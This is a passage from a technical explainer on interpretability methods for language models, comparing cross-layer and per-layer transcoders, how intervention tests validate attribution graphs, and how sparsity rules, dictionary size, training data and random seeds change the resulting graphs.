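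This case is harder to interpret because it uses a memorised text. In the same discussion, Lange mentioned that CLTs fail on memorised sequences. The team couldn't explain this, since such sequences should be the easiest for a lookup table. The licence graph may therefore reflect a more general weakness of CLTs on this kind of text. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

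### Can per-layer transcoders be wrong in the same way?

PLTs can also misdescribe a computation. The second MLP in the Boolean network reads a stream that still contains a, b, c and d. A PLT for this MLP could therefore have reconstructed the output perfectly on all 16 inputs using the same four lookup features as the simplified CLT. The PLT learned to read e, f, g and h instead, but the reconstruction loss alone didn't require this.

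Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced a clear failure with a transcoder for a single layer. The network to be explained returns the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

A transcoder trained only on random inputs found almost exactly the right features. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, which had a 1 in each of its first three entries and zeros elsewhere. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that was active on it and wrote all three outputs together. The network itself doesn't treat that input differently from any other.

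The new feature improves sparsity because it replaces three active features with one. Suppose its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes that value into each of the first three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) the activation is 1, so the outputs are correct. But if the first entry falls to 0.9, the network's outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, while the feature writes 0.9 into all three. A researcher would wrongly conclude from the feature that each output depends on all three inputs.

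Olah found that these features became stronger as either repetition or sparsity pressure increased. This suggests another explanation for the MIT licence. If the CLT's training data contained many copies of the licence, the CLT could have memorised part of it whether or not Gemma had. The feature for commas in the licence's verb list is consistent with memorisation by either the CLT or Gemma.

Unlike a CLT, a PLT has to start at every layer from the input that the model's MLP receives. Olah points out that each transcoder step has to predict the model's actual state after a single nonlinear step, which limits how far the transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the model's. The Boolean CLT, by contrast, met every reconstruction target without ever reading the second MLP's input.

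### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising next experiment is to change the sparsity penalty. The new penalty would add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. In the earlier example, the penalty for writing to nine layers would then be 9, the same as for using nine separate features. This would remove the shortcut's advantage, but it wouldn't favor the correct solution.

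Jakob Hansen had already tried summed lengths while training CLTs for Qwen3 models. He reported that this made little difference to how L0 varied across layers. It did widen the range of decoder lengths, and therefore of feature activations, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. He suggested adding a separate penalty on the decoder lengths.

The tanh may be part of the reason for the small effect. In the earlier table, taking the tanh of the summed lengths gives a penalty of about 1 for a feature that writes to nine layers, compared with 6.85 for nine separate features. Summing the lengths makes these penalties equal again only when the values inside the tanh are small enough for it to be nearly linear. Hansen reported his result informally and measured L0 rather than missing steps, so it doesn't show whether the change made the CLTs more faithful.

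A second proposal is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers. This would prevent a layer-1 feature from supplying the result of a step in layer 20. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers, including the feature's own, would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390. But a feature could still skip steps inside its window. Even a two-layer window would allow the shortcut in the Boolean network. The restriction would also split a feature that really persists over many layers into several.

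Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar restriction on residual-stream crosscoders. As they widened the window from one layer to the whole model, the loss changed fairly steadily, and no width was clearly best. A crosscoder with a limited window performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. This suggests that local windows needn't perform worse for the same training compute, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't test them on CLTs or measure faithfulness.

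Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in L0 between layers. The penalty could force a CLT to add meaningless features in a layer that does little, and it would penalise the accurate CLT in the earlier example, which has 12 features in the first layer and one in each later layer. They also propose rewarding features whose activations follow those of the model's neurons. That would tie the dictionary more closely to the computation in each layer, but it could bring back some of the neurons' mixed meanings.

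Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. During training, the loss would include

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Computing every entry would be very expensive, but multiplying both matrices by random vectors gives a cheap estimate. In the absolute-value example, this removed the feature for the repeated input, although the directions of some other features remained slightly off.

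The same comparison would detect the missing step in the Boolean network. On (+1, −1, +1, −1), a small increase in e raises i by the same amount. The CLT has no active feature that reads the second MLP's input, so its prediction doesn't change. But Olah tested the method only on a single layer and doesn't recommend an exact match in a real model. If the model stores features in superposition, a neuron that helps represent one feature also responds to others, and its Jacobian includes those unwanted effects. A transcoder that matched it exactly would have to reproduce them.

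## Can interventions show which dictionary is right?

When a CLT and a set of PLTs explain an output differently, a researcher can change a feature inside the original model and check whether it responds as each graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues treat every attribution graph as a hypothesis to test this way, because its edges describe the local replacement model rather than the original. But some edges pass these tests almost automatically, and the usual tests can miss the skipped steps that Lange and colleagues worry about.

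### Patching a feature that writes to several layers

A researcher tests a PLT feature by changing its activation, for example to zero, and adjusting one MLP's output to match. The rest of the model then runs as usual. A CLT feature writes to many MLP outputs, so it is less obvious how to change them all.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to subtract its contribution at each layer while the model runs, but this can count its effect twice. Suppose a CLT feature writes 2 units of "Copenhagen" into each of the first two MLP outputs. In the model, the second MLP reads the 2 units from the first and adds 2 more, so the total is 4. Removing the feature should bring the total to 0. But subtracting 2 after the first MLP already makes the second add 0 instead of 2, so subtracting another 2 after the second brings the total to −2.

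This happens only because the second MLP depends on the first. If both detected "Copenhagen" separately in the token's embedding, the second would still add 2, and the same procedure would correctly give 0.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the unchanged prompt and record every MLP output.
2. Choose a range of layers, and change the recorded outputs in that range by the amount that the feature's new activation implies.
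3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in that range fixed at these values. Later MLPs respond normally.

In the example, both recorded outputs change from 2 to 0, so the total is 0. Attention patterns stay fixed at their original values, as in the graph.

The drawback is that MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change. Suppose the feature is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5. The patch may change a feature in layer 3, but the fixed outputs in layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least some of that feature's later effects. If the range covers every layer, no MLP can respond, so the experiment doesn't test how the model's MLPs behave. A shorter range leaves out some of what the feature writes, so no single range captures the whole effect of a CLT feature.

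Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so a change in layer 1 can alter features in layer 2, which can alter features in layer 3. It includes these indirect effects only as the replacement model computes them, and errors can build up through the repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect effects.

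### Which edges can fail the test?

Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B. A researcher suppresses A with constrained patching, using a range that ends just before B's layer. B's new activation then depends only on A's decoder vectors, B's encoder vector, and the fixed attention and normalization. The edge from A to B was calculated from the same numbers, so B has to respond as predicted, apart from any change in normalization. Even an edge from a feature with a random decoder vector would pass this test.

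Ameisen and colleagues point out that the effects after B are the informative ones. C and the word will change as expected only if the original MLP in B's layer responds the way B's decoder predicts.

This is a problem for testing CLTs, because they turn chains of features into direct edges. In the earlier invented example, a single CLT feature replaced a chain from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" and back. Removing that feature lowers "Copenhagen" from 3 to 0 in the CLT. The model gives the same result whether the researcher patches all three layers or only the first and lets the other two respond.

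The CLT's predictions differ from the model's behavior only if the researcher removes "Denmark" itself. The CLT has no "Denmark" feature, so someone who tests only the features in its graph would never try this. A PLT graph that includes the "Denmark" step makes more predictions about knock-on effects, so interventions could show it to be wrong in more places.

### How well do graphs predict ablations?

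In case studies, interventions mostly agree with the graphs, but only roughly. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The researchers also had a lot of freedom in how they ran these tests. They usually changed several features at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. In the "DAG" example, a feature that promotes words with A in the second position had little effect on the output at −1 times its original activation but a clear effect at −5 times. They suspect that such large changes are necessary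 because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

Their more systematic test used 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and measured how much each downstream feature changed relative to its original activation. They compared these changes with the influence calculated from the graph. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had high influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

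This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which. But influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it only with the size of each change, not its direction. A graph that represented suppression as activation, or the reverse, could score just as well. Some of the pairs were also close enough together that their direct edges were almost certain to hold. The 0.72 applies to CLT graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues give no equivalent figure for PLTs.

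A similar test on the model's output measured how far each ablation shifted the predicted probabilities. Influence over all paths predicted the shift best, followed by direct edges, then activation alone.

Ablating one feature at a time also has limits, because it can miss features that matter as part of a group, as with the six neurons that act after "an". *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most CLT features had no effect when ablated alone, which it attributes to redundancy. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

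### Do perturbations spread in the same way?

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at one token in both the local model and the original model, then compared how the two responded in later layers. They tried three changes: adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder direction, and changing an earlier feature's activation. They consider the last closest to what happens in normal use.

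One layer later, the original model's and the local model's responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the original model's response were (1, 0) and the local model's were (0.8, 0.6), for example, the cosine similarity would be 0.8 and the squared error would be 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The reported figures are therefore consistent with a local response that is about the right size but points roughly 37° away from the original model's response.

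The disagreement grows over later layers. The direction of the response gets worse gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local model keeps its normalization fixed. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides by twice as much at the next normalization step, while the local model still divides by the old value.

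Larger dictionaries had better reconstruction and graph scores, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect and made larger errors in predicting its size.

The same experiment gives the most direct comparison of CLTs and PLTs. Their cosine similarities were broadly alike. PLTs had a lower normalised error one layer after the change, but errors then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths, which have fewer steps at which errors can build up.

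Neither design does clearly better on this test, and the result doesn't show whether CLTs skip steps, because a CLT can respond correctly to a change in an early feature even if it leaves out the step in between, as the "Denmark" example shows.

### A task with a known mechanism

Researchers can also study a task they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, where Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

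Goodfire's researchers trained a CLT with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers and built a graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711. For each of the ten most likely outputs, they took the 16 features with the strongest edges. They then ran the prompt with about 100 different starting years. To calculate how strongly each feature promoted each possible ending, they added up the vectors the feature writes to all layers and took the dot product of the sum with the ending's output direction.

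The CLT recovered relevant features without the series of experiments that the original study had needed. Several resembled the known neurons, but others worked differently:

| Starting years for which the feature acts | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Endings above about 12, and especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Endings from about 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Endings around 11 |
| Below 27 | Endings in the same low range, the opposite of what the task needs |
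| Odd years | Even endings |

The feature in the first row promotes 62 even after a starting year of 90. The feature in the last row was the sixth most influential of 146 features for the ending 20. In ordinary text, it activates on words such as "and" in "pros and cons", so the researchers think it may represent opposites in general.

A group of narrow features, each covering different starting years, could together produce the same behaviour as a general comparison. Goodfire's researchers expect that other prompts would reveal many more features like the one for 6 to 14.

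*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* found transcoder features for this task that looked more like the known neurons than Goodfire's features did. The choice of features could explain much of this difference, so it doesn't establish that PLTs do better here. That study chose the features whose activations varied most over 100 prompts, which favours features that depend on the starting year. Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, which also allows features that are active whatever the year.

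Goodfire's analysis also measures what features write towards the output, not the effect of removing them. It can show that a feature is relevant, but showing how much the model depends on the direction the feature writes would require an ablation.

### Recent tests on open models

*Planning or Improvisation* (2026) shows why a successful intervention may not confirm a mechanism. It repeats an experiment on how a language model plans a line of poetry, using open models and open CLTs. The original work described features for a planned word that were active at the preceding line break. The new study reproduced the shape of the intervention's effect but couldn't find those features. The original work also didn't report the strength of the intervention, so the new study used a guess.

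The paper warns that an intervention can interfere with the behaviour used to judge it. For example, if a researcher strengthens a feature that directly promotes "rabbit", the model may write "rabbit" whether or not it had planned to. The paper also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Patching doesn't need a dictionary, so it is useful for comparing two dictionaries without either one determining what the researcher can change.

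Models with known parts would allow a stricter test. One candidate is Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, in which most neurons are easy to interpret. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability of "eat". Reversing a hunger neuron's activation and multiplying it by five made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach the same level.

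Korznikov and colleagues used this model to compare SAEs with transcoders for a single layer, but did not compare PLTs with CLTs. Someone could train PLTs and a CLT on all five layers, remove an intermediate neuron, and check whether each dictionary predicts the effect. The neurons are known by design, but researchers would still need experiments to find out how they work together on each prompt.

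### Cutting the connection between two layers

A CLT feature that writes to two layers could mean that both MLPs do the same job separately, or that the second uses the result of the first. Lange and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by blocking the information that passes between the two MLPs. Removing a neuron from the second MLP wouldn't distinguish them, because it could damage the output in either case.

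A researcher could subtract the first MLP's output vector from the second MLP's input only, so that the rest of the model still receives that vector. Normalization should stay fixed so that removing the vector doesn't also rescale the rest of the input.

Suppose the first MLP writes 1 unit of "Copenhagen". The second MLP could work in three ways:

| What the second MLP does | Normal output | Output after the cut |
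|---|---|---|
| Detects "Copenhagen" in the token's embedding | 1 "Copenhagen" | 1 "Copenhagen" |
| Amplifies the "Copenhagen" written by the first MLP | 1 "Copenhagen" | 0 |
| Turns that "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" | 1 "Denmark" | 0 |

A CLT can reproduce the normal outputs in every row with a single feature that reads the embedding. This CLT would predict that the cut changes nothing, which is correct only in the first row.

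The cut alone can't distinguish amplification from a new step, and only the new step adds something the reader needs to know. The researcher also has to check whether the two MLPs write the same information, and comparing their output directions may not be enough.

The experiment is easy in the Boolean toy network, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, the researcher has to choose which vector to remove, and will probably take it from a dictionary. If that vector captures only part of what the first MLP passes to the second, the second may keep working, and the two MLPs could wrongly appear independent.

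### Same predictions or same steps?

Researchers also disagree about what a faithful dictionary should get right. In the online discussion of the Boolean network, one commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs. The commenter suggested testing the network on inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether the PLTs did better than the CLT.

Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but didn't accept this as the definition of faithfulness. One program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. If both are correct on every input, comparing their answers can't show that they take different steps.

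Suppose one program calculates 3 × 4 by adding 4 three times, and another looks up the answer in a table. Both return 12, but only the first keeps a running total. Changing that total from 8 to 9 after the second addition makes the first program return 13. Ameisen and colleagues' definition can distinguish the two programs because it compares responses to perturbations, including changes to intermediate results.

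Shabalin and Piotrowski also say that perturbing a replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original. But they assess replacement by comparing the two models' predictions on ordinary text. A lookup table could do well on that measure without responding correctly to perturbations.

Addition in language models shows why the choice of definition matters. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from other researchers that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs show separate features for different combinations of digits. Both accounts could predict the answer to each sum, but only the helix account would show that the model uses one general method. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that transcoders may match a model on individual prompts without reflecting the overall structure of its representations.

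This difference may not matter if the goal is only to predict answers, as long as the predictions also hold on new sums. It matters more if the goal is to find out whether a model calculated an answer or remembered it. Olah is concerned with both problems, because a replacement that uses a different mechanism may also generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs.

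## How do sparsity rules, size and training data change the graph?

Two teams can train the same type of dictionary on the same model and still get different graphs, because each team also chooses a rule for which features are active, a number of features and a set of training texts. The random weights at the start of training also affect the graph.

### Which features are active?

The encoder computes a pre-activation for each feature, and a sparsity rule then sets most of these values to zero. Suppose five features have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.4, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5 on one token.

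- JumpReLU compares each value with that feature's own learned threshold. If every threshold is 1, the first three features are active. Another token might activate ten features or none.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest values on every token. With *k* = 2, the first two features are active.
- BatchTopK shares a budget among all the tokens in a training batch. If a second token's largest values are 0.9 and 0.2, a budget of four gives the first token three active features and the second token one.

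TopK sets L0 exactly, while L0 in JumpReLU depends on a penalty the researcher must tune. BatchTopK can give more features to difficult tokens, but someone studying a single prompt has no batch, so researchers estimate a fixed threshold for each feature after training.

The sparsity rule also affects what a graph can predict. TopK keeps only the k features with the largest pre-activations. Suppose k is 2 and an intervention lowers the second feature from 1.4 to 1.1. A third feature, whose pre-activation stays at 1.2, then replaces it, and its activation jumps from 0 to 1.2. A graph built before the intervention contains only the features that were active then, so it can't predict this jump.

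*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often such switches happen between SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. For the main pair of SAEs, the usual linear prediction had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Applying TopK again to the predicted pre-activations reduced the error to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose features rise gradually from zero, the usual prediction had an error of 0.075.

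The corrected prediction was nevertheless less accurate than the usual one. On subject–verb agreement, its average error in predicting the model's output was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the usual prediction and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li found that when features switch on and off, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does, and the reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction, cancelling the excess. Much of the switching therefore happens in the dictionary without a matching change in the model.

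### One budget per layer or one for all?

A CLT with TopK can limit the number of active features in each layer separately or across all layers together. Suppose two features in layer 1 have scores of 2 and 0.5, and two in layer 2 have scores of 5 and 4. A limit of one feature per layer keeps the 2 and the 5, while a limit of two across both layers keeps the 5 and the 4.

Zhuo and colleagues compared these options on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 features per layer. Per-layer TopK kept 10 features active in each layer, 360 in all. Their own rule, Cross-Layer TopK, kept the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers, where a feature's score is its activation times the length of its joined decoder vectors. They also trained a CLT with BatchTopK, which shared the budget of active features across both layers and tokens, and another with JumpReLU.

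| Rule | L0 over all layers | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, shared budget | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| TopK, budget per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK, shared budget | 289 | 29.04% | 3.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

A feature counts as dead if it was never active in the last 250 training steps, which covered about 8.2 million tokens. The two graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts, chosen so that the next word was hard to predict but the model still predicted it correctly.

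BatchTopK had the lowest FVU during training, 26.98%, but lost this lead when fixed thresholds replaced selection across the batch. The researchers set each feature's threshold by averaging its smallest surviving activation over the batches in which it was active. Features tend to be active in bursts, so this average came mostly from batches with unusually strong activity. The thresholds were therefore too high, leaving only 289 features active per token.

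JumpReLU missed its target of 360 active features for a different reason. Its penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, so near the target it is too weak to stop the reconstruction loss from keeping extra features active. A stronger penalty isn't a simple solution, because many features die if L0 falls too quickly.

### Where does the shared budget go?

Under per-layer TopK, the FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The shared budget moved features towards these difficult layers. Most layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features each, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, while layer 36 had only 0.9. The shift lowered the FVU in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

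The last nine layers all got worse, by up to 2.2 points in layer 35. JumpReLU's allocation was much more uneven, ranging from 1.35 to 28.5 features per layer.

Allocating features from a shared budget gives a graph many more feature nodes in the middle layers than in the last ones. This difference partly reflects where extra features reduce the training loss most, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model does most of its computation in the middle layers.

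A shared budget also makes early features depend on later ones. If several features in layer 16 have high scores, they can push a feature in layer 3 below the cutoff, even though the model computes layer 3 first. Researchers can still build a graph, because the inputs to every layer have already been recorded. But a replacement model that runs one layer at a time can't select layer-3 features until it has computed the later scores.

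### Why did JumpReLU come second on replacement?

JumpReLU had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

Extra features can also raise the score without reducing any error. The score uses absolute values, so features that partly cancel each other still lower the error's share of a node's input.

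The difference in L0 also makes JumpReLU's disadvantage on reconstruction look smaller than it is. In a separate experiment with shared-budget TopK, FVU was proportional to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active features per layer. By this formula, a TopK CLT with 452 active features would have an FVU of about 26.3%, compared with JumpReLU's 32.2%. Training such a CLT would also test whether the number of active features explains the replacement scores.

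Most of the gaps in the table are small. The two TopK rules differ by 0.57 percentage points in FVU and 0.008 in completeness. The 0.04 gap in replacement score is more noticeable, and using the same prompts for every rule makes it more credible. But without error bars, it is hard to say whether another training run or another 100 prompts would give the same ranking. JumpReLU's lead of 0.012 over per-layer TopK is especially uncertain.

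Zhuo and colleagues also didn't test the graphs with interventions, so the scores don't show whether any of these CLTs skips steps.

The result for JumpReLU applies to one training recipe, in which two-fifths of the features died. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty slightly outperformed the alternatives they tried, but suspected that other combinations could match it.

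TopK's advantage in training speed is clearer. Because it fixes the number of active features, the software can easily skip the inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast in the Qwen3 experiment.

Training directly for a high replacement score might seem an obvious alternative, but Draye and colleagues found that it gave unstable and noisy results.

### What do more features add?

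Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but each increase in size helps less. In the Qwen3 CLTs, doubling the number of features lowered the FVU by about 11% of its value. If this trend continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern over a wider range, from 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reconstruction, automated interpretability and graph scores all improved with size, and the gains in graph scores were large but diminishing. They also trained larger dictionaries for longer, so the number of features doesn't account for all the improvement.

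The drawback of larger CLTs is that their features are narrower. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger CLTs tended to be active on fewer of the prompts.

In feature splitting, several specific features replace one general feature. The specific features may still be meaningful. Each could represent a different kind of context in which "during" is the right word, for example. But a researcher who wants to know how the model predicts "during" in general has to study many features that each explain only part of it.

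### How splitting and absorption mislead attribution

Splitting can make an important step look unimportant. Suppose a general "say during" feature has an influence of 0.3 on the output. In a larger dictionary, six features share this role, and each has an influence of 0.05. A rule that drops nodes below 0.1 would keep the general feature but remove all six specific ones. Ablating these features one at a time would also show only small effects.

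Averaging causes a similar problem if different prompts activate different specific features. A feature that adds 2 to a logit on three of twelve prompts has an average effect of 0.5. The graphs for two prompts may also have no feature in common at this step, even if the model does the same thing on both.

Absorption leaves a general feature inactive on some cases it should cover, as happened with the earlier "starts with S" feature on "short". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles.

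With such a dictionary, the graph for a prompt about Chicago could show a path from "Chicago" through "US city" to "America", while the graph for New York could show the "New York" feature promoting "America" directly. A reader might conclude that the model uses a general category for Chicago and a memorised fact for New York, although it may use the category for both.

Splitting is easier to notice than absorption, because it often leaves several similar nodes in one graph, while absorption leaves no node where the general feature should be. Good evaluation scores don't rule out either problem. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several.

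### Grouping features by hand

The usual remedy for splitting is to merge related features into the supernodes described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show. They prefer groups whose members promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction.

Features in a group don't have to mean the same thing in general. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one group's features belong together only because of what they do on that prompt. The group includes features for "Michael" and for other celebrities, and one that is more active on "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

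The edge between two groups is a weighted average. Each target feature's weight is the share of its input that comes from outside its own group, so features driven mainly by other members count less. Suppose a group has two features with outside shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If a source group supplies 0.5 of the first feature's input and 0.1 of the second's, the edge is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.42.$$

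A plain average would give 0.3.

Grouping takes a lot of work, and two researchers could group the same graph differently. The size of a group also affects interventions. In the "DAG" graph, six features promote words starting with D, but only one promotes words with A as their second letter. This is partly why suppressing that single feature at its original strength had so little effect. Grouping also can't restore a general feature that absorption has removed from the graph.

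A smaller dictionary would have more general features but would leave more of the computation in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues consider Matryoshka dictionaries a possible solution. These nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so general and specific features can coexist.

### When the training text doesn't cover the prompt

A dictionary learns features that reduce its loss on the training text. If a kind of text is rare in the training data, a feature for it reduces the loss only slightly, even if that feature would be essential for explaining a particular prompt.

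This probably explains why the graph for the malware request with scrambled spelling had almost nothing but error nodes on the scrambled words. Ameisen and colleagues weren't surprised by the errors, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Adding scrambled requests to the training text and rebuilding the graph would test this explanation.

Teams usually try to match the dictionary's training text to how people use the model. For the 18-layer model, which had only learned to predict text, Ameisen and colleagues used ordinary pretraining text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they added text from the later training that turned the model into an assistant. Zhuo and colleagues combined pretraining text, step-by-step reasoning, and instructions with answers in a 5:2:1 ratio.

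Leaving out some tokens also limits what a dictionary covers. In both training and evaluation, Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extremely large activations, which were almost always the first token of a sequence. Their FVU figures therefore provide very little evidence of how well the CLT reconstructs first tokens.

More copies of a text aren't always better, as Olah's toy example with the repeated input showed.

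### Would another training run give the same graph?

Circuits can vary even when the dictionary stays the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) rebuilt circuits in Gemma 2 2B using new example prompts drawn from the same pool. The edge overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another.

Retraining the dictionary with a different random seed also changes which features it learns, especially when the dictionary is large. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second SAE when each SAE had 512 features. The share fell to 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active features per token, so size may not be the only reason for the drop.

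Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar trend when they retrained TopK transcoders:

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a strong match in the other run | Share of all activations from matched features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The last column matters most for attribution, because a graph contains only active features. Even in the smallest transcoder, about 70% of activations came from features without a strong match.

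About 78% of the matched features in the smallest transcoder closely followed a single neuron, compared with about half in the largest. Such features made up at least 40% of graph nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders the researchers tested, but at most a third of nodes in early layers. The later parts of a graph may therefore be more reproducible than the earlier parts.

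Two dictionaries can describe the same connections even when their individual features match poorly, because one may represent with two features what the other represents with one. Li allowed for this by writing each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features from another. The experiment used six pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, each pair trained from a different seed, and measured how much of one graph's squared edge strength could be reconstructed from the other.

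Reconstruction of the first graph's active features reached 85% when it could use every feature of the second dictionary, but only 47% when it was limited to that dictionary's active features. Most of the missing connections involved features just below the TopK cutoff. Adding back the closest tenth of the inactive features recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

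The two dictionaries therefore contained much of the same information, but TopK hid different parts of it. An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so 47% is the more relevant figure for comparing two graphs. The loss was almost as large for two SAE pairs that started from the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order. This is the most direct of these tests, but it used a very small model and SAE graphs between two layers. Graphs from CLTs or PLTs could be either more stable or less stable.

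The sparsity rule also seems to affect how stable features are across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were about equally unstable, while JumpReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones. If the same holds for CLTs, the rule with the best replacement score may not give the most reproducible graphs.

Agreement between runs still wouldn't prove that a graph is faithful. If the training loss favours a shortcut, as Lange and colleagues argue for CLTs, every run could learn the same shortcut.

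*Aligned Training* (2026) made SAEs more stable across seeds by forcing the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be 1. It isn't obvious how to apply this to transcoders, whose features often need to read and write along different directions. For example, the constraint would rule out the earlier transcoder feature that read the first entry and wrote the third, because its dot product is 0.

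Another proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, may be less effective than it seemed. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), earlier tests started both runs from the same initial dictionary, which could have made the results look stable even if the method didn't help.

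## What is lost when only MLP layers have dictionaries?

A transcoder reads and writes at a single token position, whatever its training settings. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so every edge between two tokens in a transcoder graph depends on an attention head. Freezing the attention patterns makes these edges linear, but the graph then omits why the heads attended where they did, which on some prompts is the main thing a researcher wants to know.

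### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has two parts. Its query–key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and its output–value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from them. Call the token that receives information the query, with residual stream $r_Q$, and each token it could attend to a key, with stream $r_K$. Leaving out normalization, a scaling constant and the effect of word order, the head computes a score for each key and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

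$$S_K = r_Q^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_K, \qquad \alpha_K = \frac{e^{S_K}}{\sum_{K'} e^{S_{K'}}}.$$

An attention head adds $\sum_K \alpha_K W_{OV}\, r_K$ to the query token's residual stream, where $r_K$ is the residual stream at key token $K$ and $\alpha_K$ is the attention weight on that token. As Hanna and Ameisen explain, the local replacement model keeps the OV matrices, but its graph has no paths back through $W_{QK}$, which is used to compute the attention weights.

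Suppose a prompt has mentioned Aunt Sally and a man called Tom, and the model has just read "Aunt" again. In this invented example, a head's scores for the two names have two parts:

| Contribution to the score | "Sally" | "Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part of the query, with "name" on the key | 1 | 1 |
| "Aunt" on the query, with "name of an aunt" on the key | 2 | 0 |
| Total score | 3 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |

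If the head copies 4 units of "Sally" at full attention, the graph shows an edge of 0.88 × 4 = 3.52 from "Sally" to the output. In the model, removing the "name of an aunt" feature makes both attention scores 1, so the attention weight falls to 0.5 and the edge to 2. In the local replacement model, the weight is fixed, so the edge stays at 3.52 and removing the feature appears to have no effect.

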